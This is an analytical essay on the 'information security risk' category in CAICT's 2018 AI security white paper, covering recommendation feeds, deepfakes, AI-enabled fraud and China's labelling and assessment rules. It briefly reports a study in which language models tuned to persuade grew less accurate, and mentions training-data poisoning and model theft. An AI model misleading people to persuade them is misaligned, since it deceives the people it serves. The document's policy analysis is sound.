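# Information security risk in CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security

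## The 2018 white paper and the place of information security risk in it

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) in September 2018. The paper lists information security risk (信息安全风险) as one of six kinds of risk from AI. This category covers how AI spreads information and the content AI products generate. Despite its English name, it has little to do with hacking or stolen files.

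### CAICT and the publication of the paper

CAICT advises the Chinese government and also does some of its technical work. According to New America's *Profile* (2018), the academy certifies technology in China's 5G trials, takes part in security reviews of network products under the Cybersecurity Law, and provides experts to help draft legislation. Its white papers give technical detail and the ministry's view of a technology. They also help the ministry claim a role in fields where several parts of the party-state compete to set standards.

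Staff at CAICT's Security Research Institute wrote the 2018 white paper. A later Chinese book on AI security, *人工智能安全*, cites the institute as author and gives the date as 18 September 2018. The institute has close ties to government and industry. 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) wrote its later AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, with staff from Baidu, Tencent and other companies, under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau.

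English readers know the 2018 white paper mainly through DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese documents on digital policy. DigiChina published excerpts on 21 February 2019 with comments from eight experts. Two of them, Triolo and Stix, described the paper in *Online Symposium* as part of a contest over who would govern AI in China. The national AI plan of July 2017 had called for a regulatory system, but no regulator was clearly responsible for AI, and another institute under the same ministry had already overseen a white paper on AI standards in early 2018. CAICT's six categories were therefore a think tank's non-binding proposal, made while responsibility for AI was still unsettled. CAICT has remained influential. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes it as central to the country's AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate safety commitments.

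Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, accurately described the excerpts as a translation of the white paper's framework and recommendations. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives most of chapter I and all of chapter V, but leaves out chapters II to IV, which contain the detailed discussion of the risks. The 2018 definitions below follow DigiChina's English, not the Chinese original. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, another contributor to the symposium, quoted a few phrases from outside the excerpts, but they concern weapons and an arms race. The nearest source for worked examples of what AI does to information is CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), the *Artificial Intelligence Data Security White Paper* of August 2019 ("the 2019 data paper"), by the same project team. Its examples are evidence of how the team thought eleven months later, so they cannot replace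 the omitted discussion of the risks.

### Three dimensions and six risks

The project team began from a wide idea of its subject. Before the translated chapter reaches any flaw in software, it mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported in 2017. The team then divided AI security into three dimensions:

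- Risks are the harm that AI can do to cyberspace, society and the state.
- Applications are uses of AI for security purposes. The team listed six, from the detection of network intrusions to the control of financial risk, with censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among them.
- Management is the means of controlling the risks and promoting the applications: laws, standards, technical tools, assessments, trained staff and a "controllable ecology", roughly an AI industry without critical bottlenecks.

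The framework thus includes AI as both a source of danger and a tool against it. These roles are especially closely paired in information security, where the framework counts AI's spreading of content as a risk and its use in filtering content as an application.

Four of the six risks belong to cyberspace. Cybersecurity risk covers vulnerabilities and backdoors in networks and in the software frameworks developers use to build AI, and wider damage from malicious uses of AI. Data security risk covers biased training data, tampering, and the exposure of private data. Algorithmic security risk covers faults in the design and decisions of models, including "black-box" models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Information security risk covers the use of AI to spread information and the security of content in smart products.

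According to the white paper, the remaining two risks arise because problems in cyberspace affect the world outside it more directly as AI merges with the real economy. Societal security risk covers structural unemployment, damage to ethics and morality, and physical injury. National security risk covers threats to military security and the political system from the use of AI in fields such as military operations and public opinion.

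### A definition in two halves

DigiChina's English translation defines information security risk in one sentence, which joins two rather different things. One is "AI technology applied to information dissemination". Read literally, this describes an activity but no harm, since any news app that ranks its articles with a learned model applies AI to information dissemination. The definition does not specify what goes wrong or for whom.

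The other half is "information content security issues for smart products and applications". This at least identifies a problem, but "content security" is a term of art. 朱 and 王 (2021) define it in *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, a Chinese engineering study of AI and content, as both the protection of information content and its conformity with political, legal and moral requirements. If CAICT's team used the term in the same way, a voice assistant that reads out a banned text has a security problem even when it works as its makers intended and nobody has broken into it.

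Two remarks in chapter V hint at what the information security category was meant to cover. The white paper proposed trial schemes of supervision and listed "intelligent recommendation" first, ahead of automatic driving, service robots and smart homes. In a passage on public education, it warned that technology for synthesising content could make online scams harder to see through. Recommendation fits the dissemination half of the definition, and synthesis fits the content half. The white paper did not tie either remark to the category by name, so the match is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

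The translated recommendations offer little that is specific to information security risk. The white paper calls for a series of security standards covering cybersecurity, data security, algorithm security, and the application security of intelligent products and systems. Information security is missing from that list, unless the item on intelligent products is meant to cover the content half of the category. Chapter V also advises guiding public opinion, but the aim is to calm anxiety about accidents with immature AI products so that the industry has room to grow, not to address AI's effects on information.

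### "Information security" and *anquan*

In English, information security usually means keeping data confidential, intact and available to the people entitled to use it. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* (*AI Security White Paper*) uses nearly this sense. It is easy to confuse with CAICT's paper because the Chinese titles are almost the same and Huawei's English version is dated October 2018, a month after CAICT's. Huawei's paper focuses on protecting the integrity and confidentiality of models and data. It covers attacks such as slipping malicious samples into training data or stealing a model by querying it many times. In CAICT's scheme, such attacks would fall mostly under data security or algorithmic security.

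The term is ambiguous in Chinese as well as in translation. 信息安全 also has a technical use, as in the name of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. One of that committee's working groups initiated the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019) from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the other institute under the ministry. That paper deals mainly with the security of AI systems themselves. In CAICT's list, the term refers to content, since the list already covers vulnerabilities under cybersecurity, and leaks and tampering under data security. After the World AI Conference of July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities were still focused primarily on "information security and content governance".

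A second difficulty lies in the word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the white paper's title and in the name of every category. It covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the AI field tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for defence against an adversary. Translators have to choose, and they choose differently:

- The translator of CESI's paper, working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in a note that doubtful cases default to "security".
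- *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI as a security matter, counts 196 uses of 安全 in its Chinese material and glosses the word as "safety".
- ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter's translation of a more recent CAICT report, prints both words with a slash between them.

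The 2018 title could just as well be translated as *Artificial Intelligence Safety White Paper*. "Safety" would suit parts of the contents better, such as unemployment, which involves no attacker. The choice also matters for information security risk, because "security" suggests an adversary and the definition does not require one. *Anquan* covers both a forged video, which someone makes deliberately, and a recommendation system, which can narrow what a person reads without anyone intending it.

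### Public opinion sits under national security

The translated framework places AI's influence on public opinion under national security risk, alongside military operations, and treats it as a threat to the security of the political system. This is the easiest boundary for readers to miss, because information security risk covers the spread of information and so seems the natural category for influence on public opinion.

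Information security risk, the smaller category, was easy to overlook in the early English commentary, and none of the eight experts in the symposium discussed it by name. Kania described data security, cybersecurity and defects in algorithms, three of the four cyberspace risks, as the unsurprising parts of the framework. She then turned to the "hidden dangers" of AI's impact on public opinion, which she correctly placed under national security. Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center also went straight to the definition of national security, which Zhong took to mean that regulators want to curb anything in AI that could destabilise or impede the work of the government and the Communist Party.

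The white paper may separate information security risk from national security risk because, in its account, risks pass from cyberspace into society and politics. Information security risk would then describe the channel and the content, and national security risk the consequence for the state. If somebody circulated a fabricated speech by a political leader, for example, the fabrication and its spread would be a problem of information security, and any unrest that followed would be a problem of national security. This reading explains the two tiers, but it also means that a single event can belong to both, and the translated text contains no rule for deciding which label takes priority.

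If content security includes conformity with political requirements, as 朱 and 王 say, then information security risk already involves political judgement, apart from any effects on the state, so the separation does not divide politics from everything else. However, the translation does not support the simpler claim that CAICT classified political manipulation as an information security risk.

### The boundaries in the 2019 data paper

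CAICT's 2019 data paper, by the same team, came out eleven months later. Its opening chapter repeats the 2018 scheme: risks to cybersecurity, data security, algorithmic security and information security, plus challenges to the country's political, military and social security. But the next chapter treats as data security risks several matters that the 2018 framework had placed, or seemed to place, in other categories.

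| Subject | 2018 framework, as translated | 2019 data paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the spreading of information | Information security risk | Data security risk (misuse of data resources) |
| Synthetic faces, voices and video | Not named; closest to the content half of information security risk | Data security risk (deep forgery of data) |
| Effects on public opinion | National security risk | A consequence of misuse and of forgery, both within data security risk |
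| Flaws in software frameworks for building AI | Cybersecurity risk | Data security risk |
| Biased training data | Data security risk | Data security risk |
| AI review of harmful content | Security application | Data security application |

The row on software frameworks suggests that CAICT had not given up on information security risk within a year. Flaws in those frameworks had a clear place under cybersecurity in 2018, but they also became data risks in 2019, because attackers could exploit them to alter or steal the data in AI systems. The 2019 paper was about data, so it included risks that began or ended with data. Recommendation starts from records of what users do, and a deepfake starts from training data. The paper treats the finished forgery as data as well.

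The six categories, then, were probably never exclusive. Each covers an aspect of a technology, so different papers can discuss the same technology under different categories. This is a problem for anyone who uses the 2018 list as a classification, because two careful readers could put the same recommendation system in different categories and both cite CAICT in support.

Later CAICT work does not obviously depend on the 2018 white paper's list. The foreword to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on the governance of AI safety and security, names four earlier CAICT papers as its foundations, the oldest from 2021.

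## Targeted pushing of information

Targeted pushing means using a profile of a person's behaviour to choose what they see. CAICT's 2019 data paper explains how this works, though DigiChina's excerpts from the 2018 white paper do not. According to the 2019 paper, companies collect fragments of data on where people go, what they buy and how they behave, then mine them to predict tastes and habits, sort people into groups, and push information to them more precisely.

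### How recommendation works

The Integrity Institute's *Recommendation* defines the practice as a platform proactively inserting content into a user's view. This separates it from search, where the user at least types a query. A typical system runs in a loop:

1. The platform records behaviour, such as what a user opens, skips, shares or buys.
2. Software condenses the records into a profile, often a set of weighted tags such as "football" or "home loans".
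3. A model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each available item.
4. The platform ranks the items by these estimates, sometimes with extra rules for variety.
5. The user sees the top of the list and rarely reaches the rest.
6. The user's reactions become new data, and the loop starts again.

The new data only cover items that the system had already selected, so the range of topics it shows can begin to narrow. Suppose an app has 100 slots a day and four topics. A new user would click on 20% of sport items, 16% of film items, 12% of business items and 8% of foreign news, and these tastes never change. On the first day the app shows 25 items of each and gets 5, 4, 3 and 2 clicks. After that, it uses the previous day's clicks to predict each topic's share of clicks and divides the slots in the same proportions.

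| Day | Sport | Film | Business | Foreign news | Clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 14.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 29% | 21% | 14% | 15.4 |
| 3 | 46% | 30% | 17% | 7% | 16.6 |
| 6 | 71% | 23% | 5% | 1% | 18.5 |
| 11 | 90% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 19.6 |

The user liked sport two and a half times as much as foreign news, but the feed ends up nine-tenths sport. If the app ranked items strictly by predicted clicks and had enough sport items, it would fill all 100 slots with sport as early as day two, because sport leads after day one.

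A company might allow this narrowing because it raises clicks by 40%, as the last column shows. But by day eleven foreign news gets about one slot in 10,000, so the app would be unlikely to detect it if the user became interested in foreign news. Real systems often include some variety for this reason. In the example, returning 20 of the 100 slots to an even mix on day eleven would lose about one click, which suggests that a company can limit narrowing without losing many clicks.

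### Three harms in one argument

Chinese texts on recommendation tend to run together three harms that have different causes and call for different remedies.

Harmful content can reach the people most receptive to it. 朱 and 王 warned that wrongdoers exploit recommendation systems to spread harmful information (不良信息) in a more targeted and covert way. Someone who lingers on gambling videos gets more of them, while other people may see none. The content is the main problem, and the obvious remedy is to remove it or stop recommending it.

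An information cocoon (信息茧房) can form without harmful content. Every item in the sport-heavy feed could be true, lawful and well made. Any harm would come from what is missing from the feed, so deleting bad posts would not help.

In deliberate political targeting, a campaign selects people it hopes to sway and pays to reach them, though their feeds may otherwise be quite varied. Remedies for this would concern advertising and the use of personal data.

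In a single paragraph, CAICT's 2019 data paper moves from information cocoons to political targeting. According to the paper, people who mostly receive what suits them come to know the world only partially, the gap in understanding between social groups then widens, individuals' freedom of choice suffers, and social stability and even national security come under threat. Each step needs its own evidence, but the paper gives only one example, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The case is a poor example of a cocoon because it involved a company aiming advertisements at voters.

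The same paragraph credits recommendation with bringing convenience to users, profits to companies and benefits to society. It also describes the commercial abuse of using loyal customers' data to charge them more, and names the ride-hailing firm Didi and the travel site Ctrip.

### Cambridge Analytica

CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security says that Cambridge Analytica pushed false political advertisements, steered voters' views and influenced the course of the US election and Brexit. It cites no source. The data scandal was real, and Facebook estimated in 2018 that the firm may have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million people, but the evidence for the political effects is much weaker.

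The official evidence on Brexit suggests otherwise. The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had not been involved in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. Her investigators found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. They also found signs that people inside the company worried its marketing promised more than its work could deliver.

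The American claim is harder to dismiss, since the firm did work for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but that is not evidence that it changed the result. In the *American Political Science Review* in 2018, Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Small effects on some voters are still possible, and fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 election, so the firm could have made a difference. However, CAICT had no good grounds for stating that it did.

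### Experiments on real feeds

People with one-sided feeds may already have had one-sided views, so the best evidence on information cocoons comes from experiments that change what people see. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation.

Nyhan and colleagues tested something close to the cocoon hypothesis in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, published in *Nature* in 2023. About half of the content in the typical user's feed came from politically like-minded sources, and about 15% came from sources on the other side. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut the like-minded content by about a third for three months. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

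In a companion experiment in *Science*, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook users saw less incivility. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

These results count against a strong version of the cocoon theory, but they have limits. Three months is short compared with years of use, and the participants were adults in one highly polarised country. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison feed differed somewhat from the usual one.

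Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. After ten days, people who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

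Gauthier and colleagues reported an even more relevant result in *Nature* in 2026. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, they found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed made some of their political opinions more conservative. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

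Together, the experiments suggest that the kind of content a ranking promotes matters more than whether that content agrees with the user. This fits CAICT's general concern about AI in the spread of information better than the specific claim about information cocoons.

### Does a personal message persuade better?

Political targeting is based on the assumption that a message tailored to its recipient works better than a good general message. AI makes this assumption easy to test because a chatbot can write a different argument for each person.

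In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the shift in people's opinions. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate.

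Salvi and colleagues found a different result in a smaller experiment, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, in which 900 people debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between humans without such details. Personalisation may therefore help in some settings, but the larger study gives little reason to treat it as the main danger. A persuasive model giving everyone the same misleading argument could do more harm.

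### Chinese research on cocoons and rumours

Much of the Chinese writing on cocoons addresses a different concern from the American experiments. Jiang Junming (2024), a professor of Marxism at Jiangsu University, treated cocoons as a threat to "mainstream ideology" in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, an article on how recommendation algorithms affect the spread of that ideology. Jiang took the idea from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described people hearing only what they choose and what pleases them. But Jiang complained that users see what they want to see and miss what they *should* see, including the official message.

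Jiang also saw recommendation as an opportunity, because it could match political material to each person's interests and preferred format, replacing the repetitive mass messaging that leaves people bored or resentful. Jiang proposed giving mainstream content more weight and building a system that would detect rigid thinking and push a set amount of content the user dislikes. This would make feeds more varied in one sense, but could also make them more "mainstream" and less diverse.

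The article is an argument and contains no new data. Its one striking figure, that social media users have only a 5–8% chance of coming across opposing views, comes second-hand from another scholar. The figure of about 15% from Nyhan and colleagues is not directly comparable, but it is a reason to treat the 5–8% figure with caution.

In *A rumor propagation model in the context of recommendation*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2022) modelled a platform that groups similar users into "propagation domains". A rumour's spread depends on its popularity and on how many users each domain holds, whereas standard models treat a rumour like a disease that passes along social ties. Their simulations suggested that platforms could curb rumours by raising the threshold for spreading them, and that corrections must arrive sooner when people accept a rumour more readily. These findings are plausible, but they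 follow from the model's assumptions and do not show how rumours spread on a real Chinese platform.

### The 2022 recommendation provisions

China's main rules on targeted pushing are the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. According to DigiChina's translation, they cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, generated content and the dispatch of work to delivery riders and drivers.

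Several articles deal with harmful content. Providers must take measures against its spread, and Article 10 bars them from recording keywords for unlawful or harmful information as a user's interests and recommending content on that basis. This rule covers the user profile in step 2 of the loop above as well as posts. An earlier draft also banned discriminatory or biased user tags, but the final version dropped that ban.

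Article 6 also requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to display information that fits those values on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them from manipulating trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. The provisions therefore allow providers to adjust rankings to promote official values, but not for other political purposes.

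The term "information cocoon" does not appear in the provisions. Article 12 comes closest to addressing the idea, but it only encourages providers to vary what they show. The translation has "content de-weighting" where the official Chinese text has 去重, the removal of duplicates. The article also mentions breaking up clusters of content, which is a modest version of the variety rule in the example above.

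Article 17 gives users more direct control by requiring providers to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags in their profiles. A Chinese commentary, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, called this a world first but also discussed the difficulties of putting it into practice. The American experiments raise further doubts, because a chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy material and users still follow the accounts they followed under the algorithm after it is off.

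Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation must also file details of their algorithm within ten working days of launch, including its type, its field of use and a self-assessment. The authorities then have 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number, which the provider must display. Registration depends on complete paperwork, so it does not mean the authorities have found the algorithm safe. These services must also undergo a security assessment.

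The fines are small for a large platform. A provider that breaks the rules on user tags, switching off or filing can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) if it refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious. These fines do not apply to the duties on mainstream values, which authorities enforce through other laws and regulations.

From November 2024 to February 2025, the same four bodies ran a campaign against abuses of algorithms, listing cocoons and addictive feeds first. They told platforms to recommend more varied content and to stop pushing very similar items to keep users hooked. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration disciplined three large social platforms, Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo, over celebrity gossip and other trivia on their trending lists. Cocoons are harder to check for than the content of trending lists, which are public, because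 doing so requires examining individual users' feeds.

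## Fabricated content and the output of AI products

AI-made content poses an information security risk in two ways. People can use AI to fabricate something, such as a friend's face on a video call, or an AI product can give a prohibited answer on its own. In August 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing, from its messaging app QQ after they gave politically awkward answers. BabyQ reportedly said no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Chinese regulators have since addressed fabrication mainly by requiring labels on AI-made content, and chatbot answers mainly by requiring tests before release.

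### How synthetic media are made

The face-swapping software that spread online in 2018 was typically trained on two people's faces. One network compressed pictures of both into a description of pose, expression and lighting, and a separate network for each person turned that description back into a face. To make a swap, the user fed in footage of the first person and used the second person's network to generate the face. Each pair of faces required many images and hours of training, and the software could only alter existing footage. Other fakes came from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fakes and another is trained to detect them, so that both improve.

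Many newer generators use diffusion. Developers add noise to large numbers of images or clips and train a model to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image or clip, guided by a written description or a reference picture. Users no longer have to train a model or find footage to alter. By late 2025 OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 could also generate speech to match their video. In February 2026 TechNode reported that ByteDance had suspended a feature of its video model Seedance 2.0 that imitated a person's voice from a photo of their face.

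Voice cloning needs much less audio than it once did. A model learns to turn text into speech from recordings of many speakers, then uses a short recording to imitate a particular person. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a system that needed three seconds of audio, according to Fortune China (2023), but did not release its code. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, said 30 seconds from a TikTok video was enough for the tools then available.

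A language model generates text by predicting one word fragment after another. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that such tools save criminals time and correct mistakes that might otherwise reveal a scam.

### CAICT's account of fabrication

The 2018 white paper warns about synthesis and online scams in a recommendation on public education. In DigiChina's translation, the passage calls AI "inherently neutral" and attributes the danger to malicious use. CAICT proposed explaining such incidents to the public and teaching people to protect themselves. The passage does not mention labels or any duty on the companies that make the tools.

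CAICT was more alarmed by August 2019. Its data paper from that month cites Chinese face-swap videos that put the Hong Kong actor Elvis Tsui into *Aquaman* and the actress Yang Mi into the role of Huang Rong, a martial arts heroine. It also describes "deepfake 2.0", which copies a person's voice, gestures and habits as well as the face. Its example is a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg from June 2019, which it calls no different from the real man in looks, voice and movement. The video was an art project by Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, and an actor supplied the voice, so the paper overstates what AI could do at the time.

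The paper predicts three harms from deepfakes: less reliable biometric identification, a crisis of trust between people, and fake news that sways public opinion and threatens national security.

### Faces and voices as proof of identity

CAICT argued that forged audio and video were hard to detect, so they would weaken face and voice recognition and give attackers a new tool. Criminals in China were already using such forgeries by 2021. Xinhua (2022) described a gang in Hefei that turned still photos into videos of people nodding, blinking, frowning and opening their mouths. Identity checks often ask for these movements to confirm that the person on camera is live. The gang's videos cost 2 to 10 yuan each and helped criminals register phone cards. Police found more than ten gigabytes of face data on the suspects' computers, including photos of people holding their identity cards.

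Leaks make such material easier to get. CAICT's 2019 data paper mentions a breach in February of that year at a Chinese face recognition company. It exposed data on more than 2.5 million people, including identity details and images of their faces, which they cannot change as they would a stolen password.

More recent evidence also suggests that CAICT was right about the method, but it is unclear how widely the method is used or how often it works. The security company Group-IB reported more than 1,100 deepfake attempts to get through identity checks on loan applications at one Indonesian financial institution in 2024. The figure is a count of attempts, and Group-IB sells protection against them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has no separate category for defeated identity checks in its list of the ten costliest crimes of 2025.

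### Fraud and trust between people

CAICT expected cheap forgeries to fuel extortion and false evidence, and so to damage trust throughout society. Fraud is the best-documented use of such forgeries. In April 2023 a man surnamed Guo, the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou, transferred 4.3 million yuan from a company account after a video call with someone who looked and sounded like a friend. According to China Daily (2023), police and the bank stopped 3.37 million yuan, but the remaining 931,600 yuan had already gone.

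A fraudster can play a prepared video during such a call or swap faces live, as *Xinmin Weekly* (2023) explained. A police officer quoted by Zhejiang's legal newspaper in April 2025 said live swapping still required many photos from different angles. That makes people with many public photos easier targets.

The best recent figures come from the United States. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) reports total losses of $20.877 billion across more than a million complaints. Complaints involving AI therefore made up about 2% of the total and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with under $21,000 overall.

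AI did not necessarily cause the larger losses. Investment scams, which tend to be costly, made up $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They were the costliest type of fraud even without AI, with total losses of $8.6 billion. People over 60 also bore a large share of the AI losses, $352 million according to AARP.

The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, and victims may well not know that a voice or photo was synthetic. The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is still about 4% of its $148.2 billion estimate for all online crime. The estimate adjusts for unreported crimes, but not for AI that victims fail to notice.

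Fear of AI fraud has at times been out of proportion to the crime. In June 2023, Nanhai Today reported that claims of a nationwide outbreak of AI fraud in China were untrue. In Taiwan, a message told people to stay silent when they answered calls from strangers, in case AI copied their voice. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024) found this unnecessary. Experts told it that a few words of greeting over a poor line would rarely be enough to clone a voice well, and that scams using relatives' voices were still a minority.

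Such warnings may make people less trusting, but there is little direct evidence on trust between friends or relatives. There is more research on trust in news. In a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in Britain, Vaccari and Chadwick showed participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left many people uncertain and deceived fewer, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

Another possible harm is that guilty people can dismiss real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when it was reported in text, but generally not when there was video. That suggests people still trusted video more than CAICT feared, though most of the research predates the latest generators.

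### Political deepfakes

As a third harm, CAICT warned that hostile forces at home and abroad could forge videos of political leaders, that ordinary people would be unable to tell they were fake, and that unrest could follow. (The 2018 framework places the unrest under national security risk.) In 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The Conversation's *AI scam calls imitating familiar voices are a growing problem* notes that the video spread widely but that people also debunked it.

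Experiments show that political deepfakes can deceive people, but they do not show that video is more deceptive than other media. Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with fabricated scandals about a politician. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but the same false story was about as convincing when presented as text or audio. In a smaller Dutch experiment, Dobber and colleagues found that a deepfake lowered people's opinion of the politician it showed, but not of his party.

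Effects on votes are much harder to establish. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some commentators blamed the recording. De Nadal and Jančárik, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found no good basis for that claim and pointed to the country's existing distrust and pro-Russian politics.

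The 2026 US midterms had far more AI-made material. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them carried no AI disclosure. The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

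This count measures how many videos campaigns produced, but not how many voters watched them. Measuring any effect on the vote would require comparing voters who watched the videos with similar voters who did not. Many of the videos may not have been deceptive, since an AI-generated background makes no false claim about a candidate. CAICT's prediction that political forgeries would become common has held up better than its prediction of their effects.

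### China's rules on labels

Since 1 January 2020, China's rules on online audio and video services have required a conspicuous label on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning. The 2022 recommendation provisions apply to synthetic content more broadly. Article 9, in DigiChina's translation, requires a service that finds such content unlabelled to label it before passing it on.

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, set out fuller duties for the companies that offer the tools. Providers must verify users' identities, review users' inputs and the tools' outputs, and keep logs. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get separate consent from the person concerned. Providers must also add a technical mark to all content and a conspicuous label where the public might be confused, for example by a cloned voice or a swapped face. The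 provisions prohibit fake news made with these tools and forbid removing the labels.

The labelling measures of 1 September 2025 filled in the details. Visible labels must appear in or around the content. An accompanying mandatory standard requires the opening label on a video to last at least two seconds, and permits an audio signal that spells "AI" in Morse code. Providers must also embed a label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and names the provider. The EU AI Act also has a labelling duty, but the Chinese measures give platforms an explicit duty to check what users upload:

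| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An embedded label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No embedded label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| No embedded label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

Users must declare the synthetic content they post. If a user asks for a file without a visible label and accepts responsibility for labelling it, the provider may supply one but must keep records for at least six months. This helps film-makers and advertisers, but it also means an unlabelled file can be legal until someone posts it.

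Information on compliance comes mainly from enforcement. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included weak labelling. In February 2026 it announced penalties for more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content. These figures are evidence of enforcement, but they do not measure what share of synthetic content carries a label.

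Labels are also easy to lose. In October 2025, within days of Sora 2's release, 404 Media found websites that removed its visible watermark. The same month, the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with embedded credentials to eight large platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. Those platforms were not subject to China's requirement to check metadata, but a Chinese platform faces the same problem when a file's metadata has been stripped, because it must then rely on the uploader's honesty or on detection software.

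Labels on AI-generated content may have little effect even when they are not removed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Communications Psychology*, showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The videos still influenced the judgement of many people who had been specifically warned that they were fake, including some who believed the warning. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found in *PNAS Nexus* that labelling policy arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The result on fake confessions is more worrying, because an argument can be sound regardless of who wrote it.

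### Tests for what products say

Labelling a chatbot's output does not stop it from giving banned answers. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, make providers responsible for their products' content and require that content to uphold "core socialist values". Services offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register.

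A technical document of February 2024 from the national information security standards committee, TC260-003, set out how to carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, pornography and "false and harmful information".
- Discrimination.
- Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation.
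- Inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

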